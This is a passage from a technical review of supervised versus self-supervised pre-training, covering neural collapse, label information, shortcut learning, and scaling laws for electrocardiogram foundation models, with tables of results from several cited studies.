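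High class separation is bad for only some tasks. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained the last layer on 40,000 held-out ImageNet images, the networks with more separated classes did better. They describe such features as overfitted to the pre-training classes rather than to the pre-training images. The results on pets fit this description, because 25 of the dataset's 37 breeds are also ImageNet classes.

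Shared classes may also explain an apparently conflicting result from Abnar and colleagues, who found that strong weight decay on the last layer often improved few-shot transfer from JFT. Kornblith and colleagues suggest that the much larger JFT shares more classes with the target tasks, but they did not test this.

After fine-tuning, the choice of training loss made almost no difference to transfer. It had changed only about the last third of the network, and fine-tuning changes those layers substantially anyway. Collapse in the last layers therefore mainly limits transfer when the features are frozen. By itself, it is a poor explanation for the saturation that Fang and colleagues found after careful fine-tuning, for example on diabetic eye disease.

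### How common the effect is

*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) trained linear probes on each layer of networks that had learned to classify CIFAR-10. On unfamiliar classes, the later layers gave lower accuracy than earlier ones, whether the probe had to separate few classes or many. The paper calls these later layers the tunnel.

CIFAR-10 has only ten classes and tiny images, and both make the effect stronger. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, trained 64 networks and compared probe accuracy at the end of each network with that at its best layer. In 39 networks, accuracy at the end was more than 20% lower in relative terms, and in four the loss was negligible. More pre-training classes, higher resolution and varied crops of the training images all weakened the effect. Cropping and flipping the images raised accuracy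 at the end from 64% to 78% of the best layer's accuracy.

Harun, Lee and colleagues also tested widely used networks pre-trained on ImageNet. Only ResNet-50, the network in Kornblith and colleagues' main experiments, had a tunnel. Kornblith and colleagues found the same pattern in Inception v3, but the effect may be weaker in other popular networks.

Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) compared a collapsed and a less collapsed part of the same network. They added two layers with fixed weights, chosen to force collapse, between the main network and its classifier. For VGG17, a convolutional network, probes on eight unfamiliar datasets averaged 66% error on the collapsed layers and 42% just before them. Collapse also helped the network detect unfamiliar images, since it mistook 65% of them for familiar ones using the collapsed layers, compared with 88% without those layers.

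### How much information labels carry

A classifier with few or very uneven labels has less to predict, which might leave it with poorer features. Information theory gives an upper limit on how much the labels contain. A yes-or-no label that applies to a share p of the examples carries

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p) bits

A yes-or-no label carries one bit of information when it applies to half the examples, and much less when it is rare, because the answer is then nearly always "no". Li and colleagues report the prevalences below for CODE, the ECG collection on which they pre-trained their networks.

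| Diagnosis | Prevalence | Bits per recording |
|---|---|---|
| First-degree atrioventricular block | 1.5% | 0.11 |
| Right bundle branch block | 2.7% | 0.18 |
| Left bundle branch block | 1.7% | 0.12 |
| Slow sinus rhythm | 1.6% | 0.12 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 1.8% | 0.13 |
| Fast sinus rhythm | 2.1% | 0.15 |
| All six, at most | | 0.81 |

The total is a maximum because it assumes that the diagnoses are independent. A heart rhythm can't be both slow and fast, so the labels carry slightly less information. By comparison, a label chosen from 18,000 equally likely classes carries log₂(18,000), or about 14 bits. JFT has about that many classes, though they are not equally common.

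Self-supervised targets can also carry more information than labels. In Li and colleagues' contrastive pre-training, each batch held 256 segments of ECG, and the network had to match each one with its partner among the other 255. Identifying the partner takes up to 8 bits of information, about ten times as much as the six diagnoses provide.

However, a label with few bits can still teach features that transfer well, because predicting it may require features that contain much more information than the label does. An atrial fibrillation label carries only 0.13 bits, but detecting the condition requires features that describe the timing of heartbeats and the small wave before each one. Those features also help with other diagnoses, and the loss does not force the network to discard everything else. Labels with more bits don't always teach more useful features. Randomly assigning each photograph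 to one of 18,000 classes would give 14 bits per image but teach the network nothing useful about photographs.

*On the Connection between Pre-training Data Diversity and Fine-tuning Robustness* (2023) tested this on images by merging ImageNet's 1,000 classes into broader ones before pre-training. It measured robustness by comparing a fine-tuned network's accuracy on unfamiliar images with the accuracy expected from its results on familiar ones. Networks pre-trained on all 1,000 classes were the most robust. Robustness was about the same with 85 and 37 classes and fell noticeably at 17. Even with five classes, where each label carries at most 2.3 bits, pre-trained networks were clearly more robust than networks trained from scratch. On ECGs, supervised ResNets also transferred well to some related diagnoses, despite being trained on only six labels.

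### Adding diagnoses

If a shortage of labels limits transfer, adding labels should help. Li and colleagues tested this on 160,000 hospital ECGs from MIMIC-IV, labeled using a set of 927 diagnostic codes for circulatory diseases. In one series of experiments, they started with the 92 most common codes and added others at random, up to all 927. In another, they started with nine of the rarest codes and added others in the same way. Within each series, they always tested on the starting codes, so any gain had to come from learning to predict other diagnoses as well.

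Adding codes improved ID performance in both series. Li and colleagues also tested the series that started with common codes on CPSC2018, a separate dataset with nine classes such as atrial fibrillation and bundle branch block. Adding codes could improve average OOD performance, but the gains varied widely and depended strongly on which codes they added.

Counting labels seems to be a poor guide because rare labels carry little information. A code that applies to one recording in 100,000 adds only about 0.0002 bits, so even hundreds of them add little. A label's relevance to the target task may matter more than how many bits it carries. The most common code, high blood pressure, applies to 22.7% of recordings and carries 0.77 bits, nearly as much as all six diagnoses in CODE together. But doctors diagnose high blood pressure with a cuff, while they read the six CODE diagnoses directly from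 the ECG.

Architecture also affected transfer. Li and colleagues pre-trained networks of different sizes on all 927 codes and tested them on CPSC2018. The supervised Transformers did not improve reliably with size, and did worse than both the supervised ResNets and the self-supervised Transformers. The supervised ResNets did about as well as the self-supervised ones according to the paper's main text, but better at larger sizes according to its appendix. Both supervised architectures learned from the same codes, so the labels alone cannot explain the Transformers' poor transfer.

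This test of the mechanism is useful but small. It used less than a tenth as many recordings as CODE and only one OOD dataset. The codes also describe a patient's illnesses, many of which may not show up in the recording, so the results might differ with 927 labels that cardiologists had read from the ECGs themselves.

### Shortcuts

Besides discarding useful detail, a classifier may rely on a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, contains few blond men, so a network trained to recognise blond hair can label most men correctly by treating every man as not blond.

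Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) explain in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* that once the shortcut gives confident, correct answers for most examples, the loss on those examples is close to zero and the network stops learning anything else from them. The network then tends to memorise the remaining exceptions. In their experiment on online comments, the training signal from the majority of examples did vanish quickly in an ordinary classifier.

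They compared ordinary (discriminative) classifiers with generative ones. A discriminative classifier estimates p(y|x), the probability of label y given input x. A generative classifier estimates p(x|y), the probability of the whole input given the label, and picks the label with the largest p(x|y)·p(y). For text, they put a label token before each comment and trained a next-token model. To classify a new comment, they tried each label and picked the one that gave the text the lowest loss. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from a picture, and picked the label that gave the lowest denoising error.

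In the next table, "unfamiliar accuracy" means accuracy at a new hospital for the tissue scans, and accuracy on the worst-performing group, such as blond men, for the other datasets. All networks started from random weights.

| Dataset | Ordinary, familiar | Ordinary, unfamiliar | Generative, familiar | Generative, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (birds on misleading backgrounds) | 88.8% | 32.2% | 96.8% | 79.4% |
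| CelebA (hair colour) | 92.4% | 50.5% | 91.2% | 69.4% |
| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue scans) | 95.2% | 78.3% | 98.3% | 90.8% |
| FMoW (land use from satellites) | 51.1% | 27.5% | 62.8% | 35.8% |
| CivilComments (toxic comments) | 90.6% | 53.3% | 79.8% | 61.4% |

The generative classifiers did better on unfamiliar data in all five cases, although on CelebA a simple class-balancing method scored almost the same, at 68.9%. The generative image models had 395 million parameters, while ResNet-50, an ordinary classifier, had 26 million. Larger ResNets did not close the gap, so size is unlikely to explain it.

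Larger generative classifiers were more accurate on both familiar and unfamiliar data for the satellite images and the comments. On the tissue scans, however, a model 5.5 times as large did significantly worse at the new hospital than the smaller one, which Li, Kumar and Pathak attribute to overfitting on limited training data. Modelling the whole input therefore does not guarantee that OOD accuracy improves with size.

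In a simulation, each example had a genuine feature, a shortcut that indicated the correct class 90% of the time, and about a thousand noise features. When the genuine feature varied little within each class, an ordinary classifier relied on the shortcut until it had seen thousands of examples, while a simple generative method almost ignored it after 16. When the genuine feature varied more, the generative method did worse than the classifier on both familiar and unfamiliar data.

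The generative and discriminative classifiers in these experiments both learned from labels, so the experiments don't compare supervised with self-supervised pre-training. In a variant that comes closer to that comparison, Li, Kumar and Pathak added ordinary next-token prediction to a discriminative text classifier by moving the label token to the end of each comment. Adding this self-supervised objective did not remove the shortcut, and accuracy on the worst group stayed at about 35%, compared with 61% for the generative classifier.

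A ResNet-50 pre-trained on richer labels (ImageNet's 1,000 classes) and fine-tuned on CelebA did only a little better than one trained from scratch, and still fell well short of the generative classifier. The generative image classifiers are too slow for most practical uses, because each prediction takes a hundred or more denoising attempts per label.

### Class labels between masked pre-training and segmentation

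Training on labels can also damage features that a network has already learned without them. Bridge, Sun and colleagues found this in *Diminishing Returns in Self-Supervised Learning*, using small vision Transformers with 4.8 million parameters. After pre-training the networks without labels, they trained them on an intermediate task, sorting about 14,000 photographs into six kinds of scene, such as forests and mountains, and then on the final task, marking the outlines of pets.

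Adding a scene classification stage between masked pre-training and segmentation training lowered segmentation quality in every setting. With 45,000 pre-training images and 250 labelled pet images, the overlap between predicted and true regions was 43.7% without pre-training, 52.7% with masked pre-training alone, and 48.9% with the added stage, which removed about two fifths of the gain. Quality dropped most in the settings where masked pre-training had helped most.

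Bridge and colleagues suggest that the classification loss encourages every patch to describe the whole scene, whereas segmentation needs each patch to describe its own position. They tested this with an intermediate stage that had a separate label for each patch. A linear probe on single patches then reached 93% accuracy, compared with 76% after scene classification and 80% after masked pre-training alone. Part of this improvement is to be expected because the patch labels resemble what the probe had to predict.

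The training schedule may also have contributed to the damage. The scene stage made 200 passes over a small dataset at eight times the learning rate of masked pre-training, which could overwrite earlier features regardless of the labels. A shorter stage or a lower learning rate might do less damage. Larger networks might also be able to keep both kinds of feature.

### Changing the supervised recipe

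If labels add information, they should not have to make features worse. Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues (2022) argue in *No Reason for No Supervision* that the problem is how networks usually learn from labels. They borrowed two techniques from self-supervised learning. The first is a projector, a small network between the main network and the classifier, which they discard after pre-training. The projector can specialise in the pre-training classes without affecting the features that users keep. The second is multi-crop training, which uses one large crop and several small crops of each image.

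The experiments used ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet and tested with linear probes on 13 other datasets. The transfer score is the average accuracy on a logit scale, so higher is better.

| Recipe | ImageNet accuracy | Transfer score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 76.6% | 0.10 |
| With multi-crop | 79.7% | 0.25 |
| With multi-crop and a projector with one hidden layer | 79.8% | 1.15 |
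| With multi-crop and a projector with two hidden layers | 78.6% | 1.31 |
| With multi-crop and a projector with three hidden layers | 77.5% | 1.33 |

A small projector improved transfer without lowering ImageNet accuracy, while deeper ones traded some ImageNet accuracy for better transfer. Many of the networks transferred better than DINO, a leading self-supervised method, and were more accurate on ImageNet. This is strong evidence that training on labels can produce frozen features at least as good as those from self-supervision.

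The size of the improvement is partly due to a weak starting recipe, which used cosine softmax with a temperature of 0.1. Kornblith and colleagues had found that high temperatures give strongly separated classes and poor transfer. A projector might help less with plain cross-entropy. The comparison with DINO doesn't depend on the starting recipe, but all the networks had the same size and the same pre-training images. The results therefore don't show whether a projector delays saturation as network size or the number of pre-training images grows.

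Reduced collapse also doesn't fully explain why projectors help transfer. Projectors increased the distance between features of images in the same ImageNet class, as the collapse explanation predicts. But on the target datasets, Sariyildiz and colleagues found no strong link between this distance and accuracy. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) offers a possible reason. It argues that, for transfer with few labels, variation within a class is harmful only along the directions that separate the target classes, so the total spread within a class is a poor guide to accuracy.

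Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025) tried to reduce collapse directly. Besides adding the fixed layers, they used a penalty that pushes each image's features away from those of its nearest neighbour in the batch. They also replaced batch normalisation, which rescales features using the other images in the batch, with a method that uses each image alone. Average probe error on the eight unfamiliar datasets fell from 49.5% to 41.9% for VGG17 and from 49.4% to 47.7% for a small ResNet.

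For VGG17, most of the gain seems to come from the normalisation, because a version that kept batch normalisation but had all the other changes had an error of 52.0%. In a small vision Transformer, reducing collapse did not improve transfer. The measure of spread within classes more than doubled, from 2.5 to 5.8, but the error stayed at about 53%. Transformers don't normally use batch normalisation, which may be why they had less to gain.

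A different remedy is to use finer labels, which the network can only predict by keeping more detail. *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) found that pre-training on the most specific labels in ImageNet-21k gave better results on ImageNet than pre-training on broader categories. The benefit depended on whether the finer classes were meaningful and how well they matched the target task. ImageNet-21k and ImageNet contain similar photographs and related classes, so the result is only weak evidence that finer labels would help with more distant targets such as medical scans.

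## Supervised and self-supervised pre-training compared on electrocardiograms

Many comparisons of supervised and self-supervised pre-training use one network for each method, so the better method might be different at another size. Li and colleagues used both methods to pre-train more than 120 networks on ECGs. The networks had 20,000 to 200 million parameters, and the study measured how loss fell on recordings like those used in pre-training and on new tasks.

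### Two architectures, each trained both ways

The study used ResNets, which slide small filters along the whole trace, and Transformers, which received the trace cut into heartbeats. Supervised networks of both kinds learned to predict the six diagnoses in CODE. The self-supervised ResNets learned by contrastive matching, and the self-supervised Transformers learned by predicting masked heartbeats.

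In one series of experiments, Li and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on 90% of CODE, about two million recordings. In another, they kept the networks at about ten million parameters and varied the data from a few dozen recordings to two million. They measured ID loss on the remaining 10% of CODE and OOD losses with linear probes on eleven target sets.

The eleven sets come from only five collections. CPSC2018 and CSN are labelled with ordinary ECG diagnoses, mostly of heart rhythm. PTB-XL supplies five sets, which label the same 21,799 recordings in different ways, so it gets almost half the weight in an average over the eleven. EchoNext's labels record whether a patient has structural heart disease, which doctors normally diagnose with ultrasound. The last three sets, from the hospital collection MIMIC-IV, cover the patient's sex, death within a year or less, and admission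 to intensive care.

The researchers tested each network every 3,000 training steps and reported its best result. A full run had 1.5 million steps, so the reported result could be the best of 500. Selecting the best result makes the OOD losses look somewhat better than a user could count on, and it hides any decline in transfer late in training.

### Loss on familiar recordings

Supervised in-distribution loss stopped improving at about a million parameters. The fitted model-size exponents were 0.94 for Transformers and 0.91 for ResNets, so each tenfold increase in parameters removed about 88% of the remaining loss that scaling could remove, and after a few such increases there was almost nothing left to gain. Supervised Transformers with more than ten million parameters got worse because they overfitted.

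Adding more recordings kept reducing the loss. The data exponents were 0.129 for supervised Transformers and 0.39 for supervised ResNets, so ten times the data reduced the excess loss to 74% and 41% of its original value, respectively. Li and colleagues conclude that data limits supervised pre-training on CODE more than network size does. A fairly small network is enough to predict six diagnoses.

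The self-supervised networks showed no such limit. Their ID loss was still falling at the largest sizes, whether the researchers added parameters or recordings.

### Data exponents near zero

On the target tasks, the extra recordings seemed to help the supervised networks much less than the self-supervised ones. The supervised Transformers had data exponents of 0.024 on PTB-XL's rhythm labels, 0.013 on CSN and 0.004 on EchoNext. Averaged over the eleven tasks, the self-supervised exponents were 16 times as large as the supervised ones for Transformers and four times as large for ResNets.

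EchoNext shows how large the difference is on paper. For the self-supervised Transformers, the exponent was 0.366.

| | Supervised (β = 0.004) | Self-supervised (β = 0.366) |
|---|---|---|
| Excess loss left after 10 times the data | 99% | 43% |
| Excess loss left after 100 times the data | 98% | 19% |
| Data needed to halve the excess loss | about 10^75 times | 6.6 times |

Li and colleagues describe self-supervision as up to 16 times more data-efficient, but the 16 is a ratio of scaling exponents, so it doesn't mean that self-supervision needs a sixteenth of the recordings. If one exponent is 16 times another, the worse method needs 10^16 times as much data to match the improvement the better one gets from 10 times as much. Such a ratio mainly shows that the smaller exponent is close to zero.

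The self-supervised Transformer's exponent is about 90 times as large as the supervised one's, but its EchoNext loss fell only about twice as much. Between the smallest and largest amounts of data, its loss fell from 0.239 to 0.218, while the supervised Transformer's fell from 0.235 to 0.225.

Much of the discrepancy probably comes from the fitted floors. A fall from 0.235 to 0.225 over a 90,000-fold increase in data gives an exponent of 0.004 if the floor is zero, but 0.11 if the floor is 0.22. The self-supervised exponent of 0.366 fits the measured fall only with a floor of about 0.217. If the supervised floor really were zero and the self-supervised floor 0.217, the supervised Transformer would eventually reach a lower loss, but only with an impossible amount of data. The exponents are therefore a poor summary of this task.

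The EchoNext results may also contain an error. At four of the six data sizes, the supervised Transformer and ResNet have the same loss to four decimal places. That is unlikely for two different architectures and suggests that someone copied values from one column to the other.

### The losses each method reached

The next table gives the losses on eight of the eleven tasks for networks with about ten million parameters at the largest data size.

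| Target task | Supervised Transformer | Self-supervised Transformer | Supervised ResNet | Self-supervised ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPSC2018 | 0.250 | 0.223 | 0.128 | 0.190 |
| CSN | 0.115 | 0.107 | 0.068 | 0.081 |
| PTB-XL, rhythm | 0.086 | 0.081 | 0.051 | 0.073 |
| PTB-XL, five broad classes | 0.412 | 0.396 | 0.351 | 0.340 |
| EchoNext | 0.225 | 0.218 | 0.225 | 0.213 |
| Sex | 0.562 | 0.531 | 0.588 | 0.524 |
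| Death | 0.199 | 0.189 | 0.193 | 0.192 |
| Intensive care | 0.213 | 0.200 | 0.201 | 0.200 |

The supervised ResNet was clearly best on CPSC2018, CSN and the PTB-XL rhythm labels. These tasks are close to what it learned in pre-training. Four of CPSC2018's nine classes, including atrial fibrillation, are also among CODE's six diagnoses, so CPSC2018 differs from CODE mainly in its patients and recording equipment.

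Self-supervised networks were best on the other eight tasks, although the margins for death and intensive care were tiny. The difference is clearest for sex, which none of the six diagnoses describes. A classifier that gives each sex a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.693. The supervised ResNet's loss was 0.105 lower than that, and the self-supervised ResNet's was 0.170 lower.

For the Transformers, self-supervised pre-training gave a lower loss than supervised pre-training on all eleven tasks. Which method transfers better therefore depends on both the architecture and the target task.

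### Where the curves cross

CPSC2018 also shows how the ranking changes with the amount of pre-training data.

| Pre-training recordings | Supervised ResNet | Self-supervised ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| 10 to 100 | 0.331 | 0.293 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.296 | 0.243 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 0.236 | 0.231 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 0.178 | 0.225 |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 0.138 | 0.207 |
| Over 1 million | 0.128 | 0.190 |

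The supervised ResNet overtook the self-supervised one at around 10,000 recordings. The same crossover happened on CSN and the PTB-XL rhythm labels. A thousand CODE recordings contain only about 15 to 27 examples of each diagnosis, which may be why supervised pre-training started slowly.

Overall, the supervised ResNet's loss on CPSC2018 fell by 61%, compared with 35% for the self-supervised ResNet. Yet Li and colleagues report supervised data exponents below 0.13 on all the ordinary diagnostic tasks, including this one. A power law with a floor cannot fit the supervised curve well. Under such a law, each tenfold increase in data removes the same fraction of the excess loss, so each step should bring a smaller improvement than the one before, but the supervised ResNet improved most in the middle of the data range. Its low exponent reflects this poor fit and would badly mislead a developer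 deciding whether to collect a million labelled recordings.

On seven tasks, the self-supervised ResNet outperformed the supervised one at every data size. On PTB-XL's five broad classes, the gap shrank from 0.128 with a few hundred recordings to 0.011 with two million, so supervised pre-training might do better with a still larger collection. On the sex and EchoNext tasks, the gap showed no sign of closing.

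Among the self-supervised models, the ResNet predicted sex better up to about ten million parameters, and the Transformer predicted it better above that. With more than 100 million parameters, the Transformer's loss was 0.501 and the ResNet's was 0.516. Li and colleagues conclude that large self-supervised Transformers perform best on clinical tasks unlike those in pre-training.

This conclusion depends heavily on one collection, MIMIC-IV. At the largest size, the self-supervised Transformer beat the self-supervised ResNet on four of the eleven tasks, and three of those four are the MIMIC-IV tasks. The Transformer's heartbeat codebook came from earlier training on MIMIC-IV. That training used no sex or survival labels, but the codebook may still have represented that hospital's recordings unusually well. On EchoNext, where the Transformer had no such advantage, the ResNet stayed slightly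 ahead (0.213 against 0.215).

The fourth task was predicting PTB-XL's labels for the shape of the trace, and larger networks often did worse on it. The supervised Transformer's loss was 0.181 with one to ten million parameters and 0.205 with more than 100 million. The fits for this task are unreliable because the scaling formula has positive exponents and can only describe a falling curve.

### The transfer exponents

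Li and colleagues also fitted a transfer exponent, κ, for each task. For Transformers, κ averaged 0.466 with self-supervised pre-training and 0.128 with supervised pre-training. For ResNets, the averages were 0.270 and 0.133. OOD loss therefore fell more as ID loss fell after self-supervised pre-training. They report an advantage of up to 7.6 times.

That figure comes from predicting sex with ResNets, where κ was 0.383 after self-supervised pre-training and 0.050 after supervised pre-training. The value 0.050 appears in eight of the study's 44 fits. Separate estimates are unlikely to agree so often by chance, so 0.050 was probably the lowest value the fitting program allowed. If so, the size of the advantage depends on an arbitrary minimum. With a minimum of 0.025, the same data might have given a ratio of 15.

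The EchoNext exponents support the same conclusion. If κ is the ratio of the OOD exponent to the ID exponent, the supervised Transformer's data exponents give a κ of 0.004/0.129, or about 0.03. The reported value is 0.050.

One extreme value, a κ of 1.628 on the PTB-XL shape labels, also raises the average for self-supervised Transformers. The scaling fits for that task are unreliable. Without it, self-supervised Transformers still have a higher average κ than supervised ones (0.35 versus 0.09). The advantage is less consistent for ResNets, since supervised ResNets had the higher κ on three tasks.

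A higher κ did not always go with a lower loss. On PTB-XL's detailed diagnoses, the supervised ResNet had a higher κ than the self-supervised ResNet (0.164 versus 0.050) but also a higher loss. On CPSC2018, the self-supervised Transformer had twice the κ of the supervised ResNet, but its loss was 74% higher.

The supervised networks' disadvantage may also come partly from their ID loss approaching its floor quickly, which lowers κ even if they transfer no worse.

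A single κ also seems too simple for supervised Transformers. On the PTB-XL rhythm labels, dividing the OOD exponent by the ID exponent gives 0.75 for model size and 0.19 for data. The fitted κ, 0.162, is close to the ratio for data. For the same cut in excess ID loss, adding parameters therefore seems to have lowered OOD loss more than the fitted curve predicts.

### Larger networks or more recordings

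Someone with a fixed computing budget has to choose between a larger network and more recordings. If networks of every size need about the same number of passes over the data, the computing cost C is proportional to N·D. Li and colleagues minimised the joint scaling law under this constraint, which gives

α·A·N^(−α) = β·B·D^(−β)

At this point, the same percentage increase in parameters or data would reduce the loss by the same amount. As the budget C grows, the best network size increases as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best amount of data as C^(α/(α+β)). The table shows the effect of a tenfold budget increase for CPSC2018.

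| Network | Increase in parameters | Increase in recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised Transformer | 1.3 times | 7.9 times |
| Supervised ResNet | 1.6 times | 6.2 times |
| Self-supervised Transformer | 5.4 times | 1.9 times |

Under a fixed budget, supervised networks need a large share for recordings because their model-size exponents are larger than their data exponents. Extra parameters quickly remove most of the loss they can, and the remaining loss depends mainly on data. For self-supervised Transformers, the data exponent was usually the larger one, so more of the budget should go to larger networks. Li and colleagues' own calculation shows this, although at one point they interpret the larger data exponent to mean that masked pre-training benefits from more data rather than larger networks.

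Even with the best split, a larger budget may reduce the loss very little. For the supervised Transformer on the mortality task, the exponents were 0.028 and 0.011. Under the formula, 72% of the increase goes into data, but a budget ten times as large would still leave 98% of the excess loss.

The assumption about the number of passes through the data is also uncertain. Li and colleagues found that the number of passes before convergence was roughly stable, but they limited every run to the same number of steps. At that limit, a network would train on each recording about 93 times in a set of two million and 9,600 times in a set of 20,000. The calculation also leaves out the cost of labels, which could easily exceed the cost of computing for a supervised network.

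### Why architecture matters more here than in language models

With ten million parameters and all the data, the supervised ResNet had about half the supervised Transformer's loss on CPSC2018. In *LLMs on the Line*, changing a language model's architecture barely changed the curve relating ID and OOD loss. The two results are compatible because the language-model study compared models with equal ID loss, while the ECG comparison uses networks of equal size. The ResNet's loss on CPSC2018 could be lower just because it learned CODE better. The two supervised architectures have nearly equal average κ, which is consistent with this explanation but does not show that their curves have the same height.

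The ECG architectures also had different inputs. The ResNets received the continuous trace, while the Transformers received heartbeats padded or cut to a fixed length. This difference might matter most for rhythm diagnoses, which depend on the time between beats.

The ECG networks also differed from the language models in needing a new output layer, a linear probe. Al-Masud, Lopez Alcaraz and Strodthoff (2025), in *Benchmarking ECG FMs*, found that the choice of probe can change a network's ranking. Their own self-supervised network consistently did worse with a linear layer than with a layer that learned which parts of the recording to use. They suggest that its pre-training shaped the features of individual moments but not their average. Masked prediction also works on individual positions, while contrastive matching trains one vector for a whole segment. A linear probe may therefore favour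 the self-supervised ResNets in Li and colleagues' study.

Those ResNets and Transformers also learned from different self-supervised objectives, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of the objective. In *Pretraining Strategies and Scaling for ECG Foundation Models*, Al-Masud and Strodthoff (2026) trained each of three architectures with five objectives on 753,000 recordings. The architectures were a convolutional network, a Transformer and S4, which is a state-space model like Mamba.

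The table gives the average AUROC after fine-tuning on eleven tasks, calculated from the published results. AUROC is the probability that a network ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Self-supervised objective | S4 | Transformer | Convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPC: pick out the true future features | 0.932 | 0.901 | 0.898 |
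| JEPA: predict the features of hidden parts | 0.926 | 0.897 | 0.883 |
| HuBERT++: predict clusters at hidden positions, allowing partial membership | 0.929 | 0.877 | 0.893 |
| DinoSR: predict one cluster at each hidden position | 0.925 | 0.898 | 0.916 |
| data2vec: predict averaged features at hidden positions | 0.913 | 0.903 | 0.914 |

The Transformer did better than the convolutional network with CPC and JEPA, and worse with the other three objectives. A different choice of objectives could therefore have changed Li and colleagues' ranking of self-supervised architectures. The supervised comparison does not have this problem, because both architectures learned the same labels.

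S4 was best or nearly best with every objective, even though it had only 3 million parameters and the Transformer had 19 million. Al-Masud and Strodthoff conclude that architecture matters more than the pre-training objective. But their setup may have favoured S4, because they chose the learning rate using S4 networks and then used it for all three architectures, and Transformers often need a lower rate.

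### How much more data helps

Al-Masud and Strodthoff also increased the pre-training data from 18,000 to 11 million recordings. Pre-training loss fell most regularly for CPC and JEPA, with exponents of 0.189 and 0.062. Networks with lower pre-training loss tended to make fewer errors on the three target tasks they compared. Error on PTB-XL's broad classes fell fairly regularly with more data, but results on other tasks were mixed. Larger S4 networks did not reliably perform better, and four layers were better than six on most tasks.

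Wan, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *OpenECG*, pre-trained networks on up to 1.2 million recordings from nine centres and report that performance saturated earlier, at 60–70% of the data, for two of three self-supervised methods. But going from 65% to 100% of the data is only a 1.5-fold increase, and a slow power law could look like saturation over this range. With a data exponent of 0.1, for example, the increase would remove only 4% of the excess loss, which noise could hide.

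### Published ECG models after fine-tuning

Developers usually choose between finished models, which differ in almost every respect. Li and colleagues fine-tuned eight published models and compared them with networks trained from scratch. The table includes six of these eight models and the best network trained from scratch. PTB-XL counts as one of the six tasks in the average.

| Model | Architecture | Pre-training | Parameters | Recordings | Average AUROC |
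|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG-FM | Transformer | Self-supervised | 90.9 million | 1.5 million | 0.882 |
| ECGFounder | Convolutional | Supervised | 30.7 million | 10 million | 0.866 |
| ResNet (Ribeiro) | Convolutional | Supervised | 7.1 million | 2.3 million | 0.856 |
| ResNet (MERL) | Convolutional | Matching ECGs to reports | 3.9 million | 0.8 million | 0.848 |
| HuBERT-ECG | Transformer | Self-supervised | 93 million | 9.1 million | 0.839 |
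| InceptionTime | Convolutional | None | 0.5 million | None | 0.812 |
| ViT (MERL) | Transformer | Matching ECGs to reports | 5.5 million | 0.8 million | 0.805 |

Neither model size nor the amount of training data explains the ranking. HuBERT-ECG is about as large as ECG-FM and was trained on six times as many recordings, but it did worse than a ResNet with 7 million parameters. Li and colleagues found HuBERT-ECG sensitive to the fine-tuning settings. The two MERL models give the cleanest comparison of architectures because they share a training method and dataset. Of these two, the ResNet was clearly better.

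ECG-FM ranked first on average, but Al-Masud and colleagues list MIMIC-IV, PTB-XL and CPSC2018 among its pre-training data. These collections supply five of the six tasks in the average, which gave ECG-FM an advantage over ECGFounder, which was pre-trained on a separate collection. The ranking is therefore weaker evidence that large self-supervised Transformers do well on unfamiliar tasks. On EchoNext, the remaining task, ECG-FM still scored higher, at 0.819 against 0.793.

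Pre-training helped mainly on the less common tasks. On CPSC2018, InceptionTime scored 0.962 without pre-training, and the pre-trained ECG-FM scored 0.969. For predicting death, InceptionTime scored 0.737 and ECG-FM scored 0.863.

Al-Masud and colleagues benchmarked eight models on 26 tasks and found a pattern much like the one in Li and colleagues' OOD losses. ECGFounder was among the best at reading adult ECGs, a task close to its supervised pre-training, but did relatively poorly at predicting patients' discharge diagnoses. ECG-CPC, a self-supervised state-space model with 3.8 million parameters, led in five of seven task categories, including heart structure and patient characteristics. Both models learned from the same collection of 10.7 million recordings, but they have different architectures, so self-supervision may explain only part of ECG-CPC's advantage.

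The amount of target data also affected the ranking. On EchoNext, ECG-JEPA, a self-supervised Transformer, was best with fewer than about a thousand labelled recordings, and ECG-CPC was best with more.

*Foundation models for electrocardiogram interpretation* (Nolin-Lapalme, Sowa and colleagues, 2026) compares supervised and self-supervised pre-training for a hospital with many labeled ECGs. The supervised network learned 77 diagnoses from about a million ECGs. The self-supervised network learned first from 1.9 million ECGs without labels, then from the same 77 diagnoses. The two performed almost equally well on those diagnoses, with AUROCs of 0.992 and 0.990 at the original hospital and 0.983 for both at other hospitals.

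They then fine-tuned both networks on new tasks. Fine-tuned on over 500,000 ECGs to detect a weakly pumping heart, the self-supervised network scored only 0.008 higher than the supervised one. Fine-tuned on 334 ECGs to distinguish two genetic types of long QT syndrome, a rhythm disorder, it scored 0.931 and the supervised network scored 0.850. Networks trained from scratch averaged about 0.60 on the genetic task, so supervised pre-training also helped a lot.

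The self-supervised network had 90 million parameters, and the supervised one had 1.5 million. The test of the genetic task used only 127 ECGs. Part of the self-supervised network's advantage may therefore come from its size or from chance. The results fit the view that self-supervision helps most when target labels are scarce, but a comparison of networks of equal size would be more convincing.

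When Li and colleagues fitted the effective-data formula to their supervised Transformers, however, the exponent on model size was negative on all six tasks, meaning that pre-training saved more target data for smaller networks. Hernandez and colleagues found the opposite for language models.

### The same disagreement over brain recordings

Findings about scale are similarly mixed for electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity). In *Are EEG Foundation Models Worth It?* (2026), fine-tuned models did well with plenty of data from many people, but with little data they often failed to beat small networks or even classical methods without neural networks. Linear probes were consistently weak, and there was no clear scaling law.

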